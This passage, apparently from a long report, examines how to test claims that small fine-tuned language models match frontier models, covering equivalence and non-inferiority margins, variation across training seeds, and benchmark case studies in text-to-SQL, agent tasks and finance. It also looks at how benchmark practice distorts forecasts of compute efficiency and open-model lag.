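The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate. The 1.282 comes from the 20% chance of missing a true match, halved because the estimate can fall outside the margin at either end. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses 0.842, which doesn't halve the 20%. That would give about 3,300 problems, but the chance of confirming a match between equal models would then be only 60%.

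Pairing replaces $2p(1-p)$ with $d$, the share of problems on which the two models' results differ:

| Share of problems with different results | Problems needed for a 3-point margin |
|---|---|
| 48% (successes unrelated) | 4,600 |
| 30% | 2,900 |
| 20% | 1,900 |
| 12% | 1,100 |

The last row is about the best a tester could hope for. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between language models and compressed copies of them, and the median share was 12%. A small tuned model will usually differ more from a frontier generalist than a model differs from its own compressed copy. Averaging several runs per problem reduces the number of problems needed, because some of the disagreement between single attempts is due to chance.

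The margin has an even bigger effect. Halving it to 1.5 points quadruples every number in the table. Under the unpaired formula, a single run of a 30-problem exam is enough only if the margin is 37 points, which hardly anyone would accept as parity.

### Equivalence tests in practice

Two recent studies show that the method is usable. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set an equivalence margin of 5 points and compared how well systems turned the same 635 rules into workflows. GPT-5.3-chat, with some supporting software, passed the equivalence test against GPT-5.2. It would have needed a margin of 7 points to pass against Claude Opus 4.6, so the paper claims only "near-parity". Each system ran only once, so the intervals don't include variation between evaluation seeds.

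*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) tests a 1.5-billion-parameter model, tuned by reinforcement learning, against OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. People rated the sound produced by each model's settings on a five-point scale, and the equivalence margin was 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, just inside the margin. It also just excludes zero, so there is probably a small difference, which the paper claims is too small to matter. The claim of parity is properly tested, although GPT-4o mini was never a frontier model.

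Passing a parity test means little if the margin is too wide. *NOLLI* (2026) uses a margin of 10 points to test whether models do equally well on puzzles in English and Korean. That may be fine for checking that the two versions are about equally difficult, but in a test of parity with a frontier system it would allow a gap larger than many of the leads that papers report. The researcher should set the margin before seeing any scores and base it on how a difference would affect the user.

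Such tests are still rare, at least in the field Singh examined. He audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None stated a margin in advance, and none came with the problem-by-problem results a reader would need to check the claim.

Models with equal averages can also differ widely in which problems they solve. Singh compared two compressed versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 GSM8K problems. They scored 74.3% and 73.7%, but on 17.7% of the problems only one version was right.

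### Training the model again

The training seed matters little for a claim about a deployed model, because the buyer gets one particular set of parameters. It matters more for a claim about a training method, because that is a claim about what others will get when they follow the recipe, and one trained model provides only one sample of those results.

Researchers in reinforcement learning ran into this problem long before they applied the technique to language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two studies of it. In 2018 Henderson and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and changed only the random seed. The learning curves differed so much that an algorithm's runs with good seeds looked like runs of a different algorithm. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues examined comparisons on Atari games that used five training runs per game. According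 to the survey, a change with no real effect could look like an improvement more than half the time, and several widely cited advances vanished or reversed once the researchers accounted for chance.

Recent measurements for language models are mostly more reassuring. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.6 points across three training runs of each recipe, for scores averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports up to 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model tuned for programming and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports 1.0 for a 35-billion-parameter agent on familiar tasks.

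Scores on a single small test vary more, but not necessarily because of training. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three runs of the same recipe scored 26.5, 24.2 and 24.6 on AIME 2024, a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Each score averages 16 attempts per problem. If the standard deviation for a single evaluation run is 4.8 points, as Hochlehnert and colleagues report, the evaluation seed alone would produce a standard deviation of 4.8/√16, or 1.2 points. The three runs' averages over all six benchmarks differed by less than a point.

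Some studies find much more variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times identically, and accuracy varied by 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe it tested. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, trained an agent that operates websites to correct specific mistakes. Five training runs meant to make it click a particular filter succeeded on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of test screens. The seed explained at most 10% of the variation in the three tasks they analysed. The rest came from which examples were drawn for training and from small computing differences between runs, so fixing the seed would not have made the results repeatable. They estimate that a typical published gain, measured in a single run under similar conditions, would have the wrong sign about a third of the time.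 That estimate probably doesn't apply to benchmarks with many different problems, because learning to make one specific click may be more all-or-nothing than improving at mathematics.

The number of training runs needed follows from the variation. If scores have a standard deviation of $s$ between training runs, detecting a gain of $\delta$ with the usual 5% error rate and 80% power takes about

$$\frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

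runs of each recipe. For a 2-point gain, that is four runs when $s$ is 1 point and nearly 100 when $s$ is 5.

A good test on many attempts cannot make up for a single training run. Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, compared their method, Cue-GRPO, with a standard one on 90 AIME problems, with 256 attempts at each. These are the single-attempt scores (pass@1) for three training seeds:

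| Training seed | Cue-GRPO | Standard method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (the main experiment) | 8.6 | 7.6 | +1.0 |
| 7 | 8.3 | 8.4 | −0.1 |
| 123 | 8.2 | 8.7 | −0.5 |

For seed 42, a paired test found Cue-GRPO ahead, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.6 points. The calculation is sound, but it compares only two particular models, and the other two seeds give the opposite ranking. Cao and colleagues' main claim, however, is about problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, and on that measure their method led with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points.

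### Choosing the best run

Training software periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. If a team scores each checkpoint on the benchmark and reports the highest result, luck inflates the score, just as it does when a tester picks the best of several temperatures. *DyJR* (2026) scored checkpoints on its six test benchmarks, without separate validation problems, and warns of this bias. The bias did not affect its results, because the last checkpoint scored highest in every run. *MLToolBench* avoids the bias by testing only the final checkpoint of each run.

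Choosing among training runs or recipes has the same effect. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five will score about 1.2 points above the recipe's average. If a team tries 20 changes that do nothing and tests each at the usual 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look like a significant improvement. Readers usually can't correct for this, because papers seldom list everything the team tried.

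Releasing the best of several models is fine, provided that the team chose it on separate problems, as with sampling settings.

### Twenty tasks

Song, Kwak and Chang (2026), in *String*, tuned four open models to use their software for agents and tested each before and after on the same 20 tasks:

| Model | Solved before | Solved after | Reduction in tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12 | 14 | 65% |
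| Gemma 4-E4B | 13 | 16 | 79% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17 | 17 | 52% |
| Gemma 4-31B | 16 | 18 | 78% |

Each task is worth 5 points, so the gains of 10, 15, 0 and 10 points are net gains of only two, three, zero and two tasks. Even if the largest gain came from three newly solved tasks and no newly failed ones, chance would produce a split that uneven between two equally good models a quarter of the time. The final score of 18 out of 20 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so a matching score from a frontier generalist would have been very weak evidence of parity.

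Song and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and point out that 20 tasks are too few to detect differences below 5 points. The evidence that the tuned models need fewer tokens is much stronger, since token use fell by at least half for every model.

### When more training is too expensive

The obvious objection to requiring repeated training runs is that they take too much compute. In Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, individual experiments took up to 16,000 GPU-hours, and the largest run took 100,000. Few teams could repeat such training five times for every recipe, and requiring it would shut most universities out of the field.

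As a compromise, Khatri and colleagues trained with their main recipe three times, found that the plateau in its success rate varied by about 2 percentage points either way, and used that as the margin of error for recipes they ran only once. This assumes that all the recipes are roughly equally variable. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the variation, since the true standard deviation could be half the measured one or several times as large. That is still much better than no estimate. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, it took only one additional training run to reveal the 7.7-point swing.

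A team can also estimate the uncertainty of a large run by repeating the training on a smaller model. The results in *Correctness vs Efficiency* suggest that smaller models vary more. If so, the estimate would be too high, which is a fairly safe error.

Large effects take fewer runs to detect. *QLPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times with each of two methods. Accuracy was 68.7 with one and 69.0 with the other, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. But the new method shortened answers by 27% overall, and its answers were shorter with every seed.

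Most of the other remedies cost little, because testing is far cheaper than training. A team can run a small exam ten times, add larger benchmarks, and publish which problems each model solved so others can do the paired comparison. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) does the calculations, including for grouped questions. A team that can afford only one training run can still test the resulting model thoroughly and limit its claim to that model, leaving open whether the same training recipe would produce an equally good model again.

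## What does a comparison that holds up look like?

More runs and more questions make a comparison more precise, but precision doesn't help if the comparison leaves out the rival that matters. A sound design therefore starts with a list of versions to test, which experimenters call the arms of the study. Suppose that the firm with the invoices does this properly and gets these (invented) scores:

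| Version tested | Firm's own invoices (% correct) | Invoices from another country (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, before tuning | 58 | 55 |
| Small model, after tuning | 91 | 70 |
| Frontier model, one-line prompt | 84 | 83 |
| Frontier model, firm's written rules and 40 worked examples | 89 | 86 |
| Frontier model, tuned on the same invoices | 95 | 87 |

Every version runs in the same harness, with settings the firm chose using separate practice invoices. The firm records which invoices each version got right, so it can compare the versions invoice by invoice. Before anyone sees a score, the firm writes down an equivalence margin of 3 points.

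The small model's gain from tuning supports the method claim. To find out which part of the training recipe helped, the firm would need another copy of the model trained in a more ordinary way, like Preply's copy trained on uncleaned data.

For the deployment claim, the firm should compare the tuned small model with the well-prompted frontier model on its own invoices. The lead is then 2 points instead of 7. That is enough, because the small model costs a fortieth as much and only has to avoid being clearly worse. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. If $\hat\delta$ is the measured lead, $SE$ its standard error and $m$ the margin, the tuned model passes when

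$$\hat\delta - 1.645 \times SE > -m$$

Testing only whether the cheaper model is not meaningfully worse takes just over a quarter fewer questions than a full test of equivalence, because it doesn't have to rule out that the cheaper model is better.

The capability claim needs the most evidence, and the results here contradict it. When both models have trained on the invoices, the frontier model leads by 95 to 91, and on foreign invoices even the untuned frontier model is far ahead. A tester who can't tune the frontier model has to rely mainly on the second column.

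The one-line prompt supports none of the three claims by itself, but it shows that 5 of the 7 points in the original lead came from poor prompting.

Running every model through the same software and service also prevents false differences in scores. In *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026), one model's scores on two services seemed to differ by three points. Most of the gap came from a defect in one provider's output, and repairing it left the scores less than half a point apart.

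### Text-to-SQL: a corrected test and a large tuned model

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning an ordinary question into a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. In BIRD, a widely used benchmark, the model gets a question, a description of the database and notes on terminology. Its query counts as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query written by an annotator.

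Many of BIRD's questions, notes and reference queries contain mistakes. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) checked 498 questions from a standard subset and found errors in 263 (52.8%). They also corrected a separate sample of 100 questions and retested 16 systems on it. Some moved as many as nine places in the ranking. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to a tie for first. A lead of a few points on the original questions was therefore weak evidence that one system was better than another.

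The same group, at the University of Illinois, went on to correct 2,500 of BIRD's training examples and used them to tune Kimi-K2.6 with RLVR. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, announced the results in August, and Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, give the technical details. These are the scores on the 498 questions with corrected reference queries:

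| Version tested | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6, trained on uncorrected examples | about 74 |
| Kimi-K2.6, untuned | about 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 | mid-80s |
| Kimi-K2.6, trained on corrected examples | 88.55 |
| The same, with an improved reward | 91.37 |
| The same, with a vote among 16 answers | 92.97 |

The improved reward gives less credit to a query that returns the right result only by luck. For example, a query that averages the prices of single items instead of whole orders gets the right answer if every order in the database contains just one item. In a trial run, about a third of the queries that earned a reward were not equivalent to the reference query. The improved reward also penalises the model if it doesn't work through the notes.

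Kimi-K2.6 is one of the strongest open models, not a small one, and it scored only a few points below the frontier systems before any tuning. The result shows what specialised training can add to a model that is already good, but it provides little evidence about whether small models have caught up.

The comparison is very good evidence for the training method. The untuned model got the same detailed prompt as the best tuned version, so the prompt doesn't explain the 10-point gain. Training on uncorrected examples with the same improved reward made the model worse, which is strong evidence that the corrections mattered. Zhu and Choi report one score for each training recipe, but the 17-point gap between corrected and uncorrected data is much larger than the usual variation between training runs.

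The comparison with frontier models is harder to interpret, partly because the corrections to the training and test data follow similar conventions. The same people worked on both, with help from an AI reviewer built on the same OpenAI model, although the company Arcwise had made a first pass over the test. Their checklist for the training data covers ties, duplicates and missing values, and some of the same conventions apply in the test. For instance, one corrected test query now leaves out rows that have no school name.

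Most of these habits are good SQL practice. If two films tie for the most ratings, a query that returns only one of them is wrong, and a frontier model that writes it should lose the point. *SALUS* (2026), another audit of BIRD, also counts ignoring ties as an error.

Questions with more than one reasonable reading are a bigger problem. Zhu and Choi examined the 34 questions their best version got wrong on this test and judged that in 24 of them the model had chosen a defensible reading that differed from the reference. For example, "Fresno schools" could mean schools in the city or in the county. Frontier models probably lose points in the same way, and a model fine-tuned on 2,500 examples from the same source can learn which reading BIRD's annotators tend to prefer. Zhu and Choi sorted only their own model's mistakes this way. Sorting the frontier models' mistakes too would show how much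 of the lead comes from better SQL.

Giving the frontier models the checklist would also be easy, since it is already written down and has only 15 questions. GPT-5.2, the only frontier generalist in the technical report, got the same prompt as the tuned model. That prompt covers the output format and the use of the notes, but not ties, duplicates or missing values. Zhu and colleagues don't describe the prompts they gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5.

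A different harness might also help the frontier models. In *Iteration Without Elaboration*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had untuned models build each query in small steps, with software checking every step. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on 200 questions about hospital records from 53% to 87%. The gain for GPT-5.6 on BIRD would probably be much smaller, because Claude's 53% came from writing each query in one go, whereas Zhu and Choi's harness lets a model explore the database for up to five turns. Lu and colleagues also got 84.5% on corrected BIRD questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model. That figure isn't comparable with those in the table, because their AI judge accepted answers with harmless extra columns.

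Chance could explain the smaller of the two leads. If a frontier model scores 85%, the version trained only on corrected examples leads by about 3.5 points, with a 95% margin of error of 4.2 points, assuming the scores are independent. With the improved reward, the lead is 6.4 points and the margin is 4.0, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

The evidence from outside BIRD comes from another tuned model, Qwen3-235B. On 135 harder questions from a benchmark called Spider 2, it answered three more correctly than the best rival system, which uses GPT-5.2 (37.0% against 34.8%). It also beat a copy trained on uncorrected examples by 12 points, but training on those examples had made Kimi perform worse than it did untuned. To show that tuning helped on Spider 2, Zhu and Choi would need to report the untuned Qwen3-235B's score.

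Zhu and colleagues also say that their model exceeds human performance, which BIRD's developers put at 92.96%. The comparison with human experts is only approximate, because they answered a different set of BIRD questions, not the corrected ones.

### Noeri: eight benchmarks and a one-sided harness

Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) makes a broader comparison and reports it in detail that few companies provide. The company's automated loop adapts open models to a particular job by improving the training data, the model and the harness together. In November it published results on eight benchmarks, all built by other organisations, using tasks held out from the loop. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol at several levels of reasoning effort, usually ran each test three times, and gave a standard error and a cost for every score.

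The table compares Noeri's highest score on each benchmark with the highest score by either rival. The lowest plausible lead is the left side of the non-inferiority formula, calculated as if the two scores were unrelated.

| Benchmark | Noeri | Best rival | Lead | Lowest plausible lead | Noeri's cost as a share of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey LAB (law) | 40.5 | 18.5 | +22.0 | +15.4 | 14% |
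| EnterpriseOps-Gym (business operations) | 50.4 | 35.8 | +14.6 | +5.8 | 5% |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 67.8 | 56.0 | +11.8 | +3.4 | 140% |
| PRBench (finance and law) | 66.0 | 55.4 | +10.6 | +7.9 | 25% |
| HealthBench Professional (healthcare) | 66.1 | 61.0 | +5.1 | −0.7 | 198% |
| MLCR (medical records) | 79.9 | 79.9 | 0.0 | −8.5 | 13% |
| DrugDiscoveryBench | 75.7 | 75.8 | −0.1 | −13.1 | 71% |
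| LabBench2 (biology research) | 80.0 | 81.4 | −1.4 | −7.7 | 62% |

Noeri clearly leads on four benchmarks and probably leads on HealthBench Professional. On the other three, it is level with the better rival or slightly behind, so its claim that the resulting systems outperform both rivals is too broad. Those three results don't show that the systems perform equally well either. On DrugDiscoveryBench, for example, Noeri's system could plausibly be 13 points worse. A paired comparison would probably reduce this uncertainty.

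The highest scores don't always come at "a fraction of the cost". On AutomationBench, Noeri's best system costs 40% more than Opus 5.5, and its cheaper systems score about the same as Opus. But on HealthBench Professional, a cheaper version scored 65.8 at about half the cost of GPT-6.2 Sol. It plausibly trails Sol by at most 0.9 points, so it would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of only 1 point.

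It is unclear how much the models themselves improved. On PRBench, untuned DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 48.7, and Noeri's system built on it scored 66.0. Those 17 points include the effect of a better harness, which the rivals did not get. Claude Opus 4.5 gained almost ten points on SWE-bench Pro from a change of harness alone. A similar gain for Opus 5.5 would nearly erase Noeri's lead on PRBench, but not its lead on Harvey LAB. Using the same loop to improve a harness for Opus 5.5, then testing the model in it, would settle the question.

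For a buyer, the harness is part of the product, so the comparison is fair if the alternative is to use Opus 5.5 as it comes. A company with good engineers could also improve the harness around Opus, and should compare Noeri's system with that option, including the cost of the engineers' time.

Noeri chose Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol as the models most teams deploy, but Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra models were also on sale and are more capable overall. The choice therefore suits a claim about deployment but not one about the frontier. It may make little difference on some tasks. For example, Snorkel AI's *Finance Reasoning* page lists both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 at 65.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a test of software engineering.

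The unseen tasks come from the same benchmarks as the tasks the loop practised on, so they can't show whether a system adapted to Harvey LAB would do well on legal work from another source.

### rLLM-FinQA-4B: a small model against an old giant

The third result does involve a small model. rLLM, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions about companies' finances by querying tables from their annual reports. The data company Snorkel AI provided the test questions and the software environment. *Stop Making Models Bigger, Make Them Behave* (Crawford, 2026) reports results on the main set of questions and on a harder set of 79. Featherless AI's *rLLM FinQA 4B* adds the untuned model's score on the main set.

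| Model | Main test, 290 questions (%) | Harder test, 79 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untuned | 27.9 | 13.9 |
| rLLM-FinQA-4B | 59.7 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.4 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6 | |
| GPT-5-nano | | 26.6 |

Tuning more than doubled the small model's score on the main test. The gain of 31.8 points has a 95% interval of about 24 to 39, so it is far too large to be luck.

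The lead over Qwen3-235B is much less certain. It is 8.3 points, or about 24 questions, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.597 \times 0.403}{290} + \frac{0.514 \times 0.486}{290}} \approx 0.041$$

The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.2 to 16.4 points and only just excludes zero. The 290 questions cover only 22 companies, according to Snorkel AI, so they aren't fully independent and the true uncertainty may be greater. A paired comparison could reduce it. On the harder test, the lead is six questions and the interval runs from about −5 to 21 points.

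rLLM says that its model "rivals" Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 0.9 points higher. The 90% interval for the difference runs from 7.6 points in Gemini's favour to 5.8 in the small model's, so the claim would pass an equivalence test only with a margin of nearly 8 points.

Qwen3-235B is large, but it dates from 2025 and wasn't a frontier model when the result came out in February 2026. Google had by then also released Gemini 3 Pro, the successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Snorkel AI itself notes that frontier closed models are more accurate on this kind of task than most open ones. ZenML's *Using RL to Make a 4B Parameter Model Outperform a 235B Parameter* (2026) describes the version of Qwen3-235B tested as quantized, meaning its parameters were stored with less precision to save memory, which can lower accuracy. On the harder test, the tuned model only equals GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's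 GPT-5 family. The result is evidence that tuning can make up for a large difference in size, but not that a 4-billion-parameter model has reached the frontier.

Crawford's main example is a question about how fast YouTube's advertising revenue grew between 2023 and 2024. The larger model, Qwen3-235B, queried a table that didn't exist, guessed another name that was also wrong, and then made up an answer. It had a tool for listing the tables but didn't use it. The tuned model listed the tables first, queried a column that didn't exist, and used the error message to correct its query. An instruction to list the tables before querying them would have taken a minute to add to the prompt and might have closed much of the gap.

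The tuned model's new habits seem to carry over to harder questions. Snorkel AI's *How Tool Discipline Let a 4B Model Outsmart a 235B Giant* (2026) reports that training only on questions that a single table could answer worked best, scoring 66.3% on an internal test against 61.6% for a mixture of single-table and multi-table questions. The model's score still nearly doubled on the harder test, which requires several tables. But the small model practised with the same four tools it used in the test, so its score with unfamiliar tools might be lower.

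### Which of these wins should a buyer act on?

All three results come from parties with something to gain, though that doesn't make the figures wrong. Thinking Machines, which published the text-to-SQL work, sells the training service that produced the model. Bridgewater helped pay for the research, and one of the four researchers works there. Noeri sells specialised models. Snorkel AI sells expert data and training environments, and the rLLM team develops the training software. In each case, the people who built the tuned model or supplied its training also chose the models it was compared with, and in two cases they or their partners wrote or corrected the test.

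No independent replication of the text-to-SQL or rLLM-FinQA-4B results seems to have appeared, and Noeri's results are less than two weeks old. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes the text-to-SQL model as the first with reported human-level accuracy, but it repeats the developers' own figures. Featherless AI and ZenML do the same for rLLM-FinQA-4B. Checking either result would be fairly cheap. Zhu and Choi have released their code, data and question-by-question results, and rLLM has released its model and dataset. Snorkel AI says a training run for rLLM-FinQA-4B costs under $500.

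Until someone does, Noeri's leads on Harvey LAB, EnterpriseOps-Gym and PRBench are the group's strongest claims for deployment. The leads are too large to be chance, and the systems cost at most a quarter as much as the best rival. These results apply to a team that would otherwise use Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol without building its own harness. The AutomationBench win also counts for a buyer who will pay more for accuracy. The three near-ties need testing on more tasks before a buyer can treat the cheaper system as equally good.

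The tuned model's text-to-SQL win holds up for the version with the improved reward, on questions like BIRD's. That version costs about $0.035 per query, or $0.56 with 16 answers per question, which Zhu and colleagues put at 12% to 15% of the frontier models' cost. Even if better prompts brought the frontier models up to its score, the tuned model would still be the better purchase. A company should first try it on its own databases, though, because small differences on BIRD predict little about results on other databases. Lu and colleagues tested four systems, all running on the same model, that scored within 1.2 points of one another on BIRD but were up to 9 points apart on hospital records.

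The rLLM-FinQA-4B result is useful to a bank that must keep its data on its own computers and is choosing between the two Qwen models. The small model runs on a single graphics processor and is probably more accurate at this job. The result doesn't settle the choice for a bank that can send its data to an outside provider, because the comparison includes no model that was at the frontier in February 2026.

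## How do these comparisons distort forecasts of AI capability?

Forecasters need to know why rLLM-FinQA-4B outscored Qwen3-235B, even if a bank choosing between the two doesn't, because results like this one feed into estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper. The larger model has about 59 times as many parameters, from which a forecaster could mistakenly infer that the computing power needed for this level of ability has fallen 59-fold. Extending that pace for a couple more years would lead to the prediction that today's frontier systems will run on a phone.

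The reasoning has four steps:

1. A small model scores as high as a large one on benchmark B.
2. B measures general ability, and does so equally well for both models.
3. The small model therefore has the large model's general ability.
4. The compute needed for that ability has therefore fallen by the ratio of the two models' sizes.

Step 1 is often true. Step 2 usually fails if only the small model trained on B's task, because that training raises its score on B by more than it raises its ability elsewhere. VibeThinker-3B beats Gemini 3 Pro on AIME26 but trails it by almost 22 points on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Applied to AIME26, the argument implies that 3 billion parameters are enough to match Gemini, but applied to GPQA-Diamond, it implies that they are nowhere near enough. The two results would be consistent if both tests measured general ability in both models.

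Another problem with step 4 is that a model's size doesn't determine how much compute it took to train. Llama 3 8B, for example, took about as much training compute as Llama 2 70B.

### From points to multiples of compute

Forecasters often express a lead in points as a multiple of compute. Over the middle of a benchmark's range, scores tend to rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of pretraining compute. If each tenfold increase adds $s$ points, a lead of $\Delta$ points is worth a factor of

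$$10^{\Delta / s}$$

Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute adds $s = 20$ points to a score. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, newer models led older ones by 19 points on GSM8K at equal compute. That lead is equivalent to about 8.9 times as much compute ($10^{19/20}$), so training would seem to have become about nine times as efficient. After every model was fine-tuned on the same task data, the lead was half a point, which is equivalent to 1.06 times as much compute, or a 6% gain in efficiency.

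The slope of 20 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Points gained per tenfold compute | What a 19-point lead seems to be worth | What a 0.5-point lead seems to be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79-fold | 1.12-fold |
| 20 | 8.9-fold | 1.06-fold |
| 40 | 3.0-fold | 1.03-fold |

The more slowly a benchmark's scores rise with compute, the more the conversion exaggerates the effect of practice.

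Training efficiency may still have improved, because giving the models equal practice may also have erased some real improvements. But the ninefold gain in efficiency suggested by the original scores probably reflects mostly practice.

*Algorithm Baselines* (2025), the results page of the reinforcement learning library verl, reports an even larger apparent gain. Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 23.9% on GSM8K as released, 52.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 64.0% after further reinforcement learning. At a slope of 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, the 40-point gain corresponds to a hundredfold increase. All three versions share the same pretraining, but when tuned and untuned models have different names, it is easy to mistake such a gain for a hundredfold improvement in pretraining efficiency.

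The page also lists a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which scored 49.6% as released and 56.7% after reinforcement learning. It led Gemma, a model about four times its size, by 26 points before tuning and trailed it by 7 afterward. Their training differed, since only Gemma had a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. Still, a forecaster who saw only the scores from before tuning would have drawn a striking conclusion about small models, while the scores from after tuning would have seemed normal.

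In June 2026 Hugh Zhang reported that he had trained GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to score 24% on GSM8K by using supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. This matched a tuned 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, although even the largest GPT-2 has only 1.5 billion parameters. The result means that a weaker model than GPT-3 can learn to solve some of these problems with good enough post-training. It can't mean that pretraining has become more efficient, because GPT-2's pretraining has not changed since 2019.

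GPT-2 learned from solutions that a newer model wrote, so some of its improvement came from the newer model's training. A comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-3 leaves that training out. GPT-3 would presumably have improved too if it had been trained on the same solutions. A score of 24% on grade-school word problems is also weak evidence of whether GPT-2 can match GPT-3 on other tasks.

### Compute that the parameter count leaves out

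Models commonly learn from a stronger model's solutions, as VibeThinker-3B did at the start of its training. The cost of training such a model is the cost of copying a skill that another model already has, which may be far less than the cost of reaching that skill first. It can therefore be used to forecast when small models will catch up, but not how fast the frontier will advance.

Parameter count also doesn't reflect how many tokens a model generates for each answer. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter. A 3-billion-parameter model that generates 30,000 tokens of reasoning therefore uses about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, the same as a 30-billion-parameter model that generates 3,000. If their answers are equally good, the smaller model saves memory but not computation.

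In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times as much compute per answer typically takes 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. Developers could make increases of that size recently because they started from a very low base, but he expects further ones to become impractical soon. Most later gains would then have to come from longer reasoning, which makes every answer more expensive.

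If Ord is right, extrapolating the recent trend in tuned models would overestimate their future scores and underestimate the cost of running them. His data come from large systems, though, and a small model trained on a single task may still be at the low-cost end of the curve.

### How many months behind?

People also commonly describe progress by counting how many months one group of models trails another. Most such estimates compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Open-weight models can be large; Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American one, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. But most small tuned models start from an open-weight model, and people misjudge small tuned models and open-weight models in the same way, by treating a tie on one benchmark as a lag of zero.

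A reader who saw only the CyberGym scores for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, would conclude that it had closed the gap with top US models in cybersecurity. CyberGym tests whether a model can find software vulnerabilities. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the company's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

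The research group Epoch AI combines several cybersecurity tests into one index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models by six to seven months on that index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scores 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By October, the best closed models had reached 171. The estimate is rough because some of the scores rest on only a few tests, but it is hard to reconcile with parity between GLM-5.3 and the best closed models.

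The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the lag also depends on the length of the task. It tested GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model, released in June 2026. On short tasks that each test one skill, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through on its own, it performed only about as well as Opus 4.5 from the previous November, a lag of seven months. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but still behind the US frontier.

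Broader measures show shorter gaps. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own general index in the first part of 2026.

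### Public and private tests

The best evidence that practice affects these estimates comes from *How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis of 17 benchmarks published on the forum LessWrong. For each benchmark, the analysts set threshold scores, usually five percentage points apart. They measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

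The open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions are unpublished. The analysts suggest that developers of open models fail to remove some benchmark questions from their training data, or train towards the public tests, or both. They suspect that the gap is larger in real work, because even private benchmarks tend to use the kinds of tasks that developers train on.

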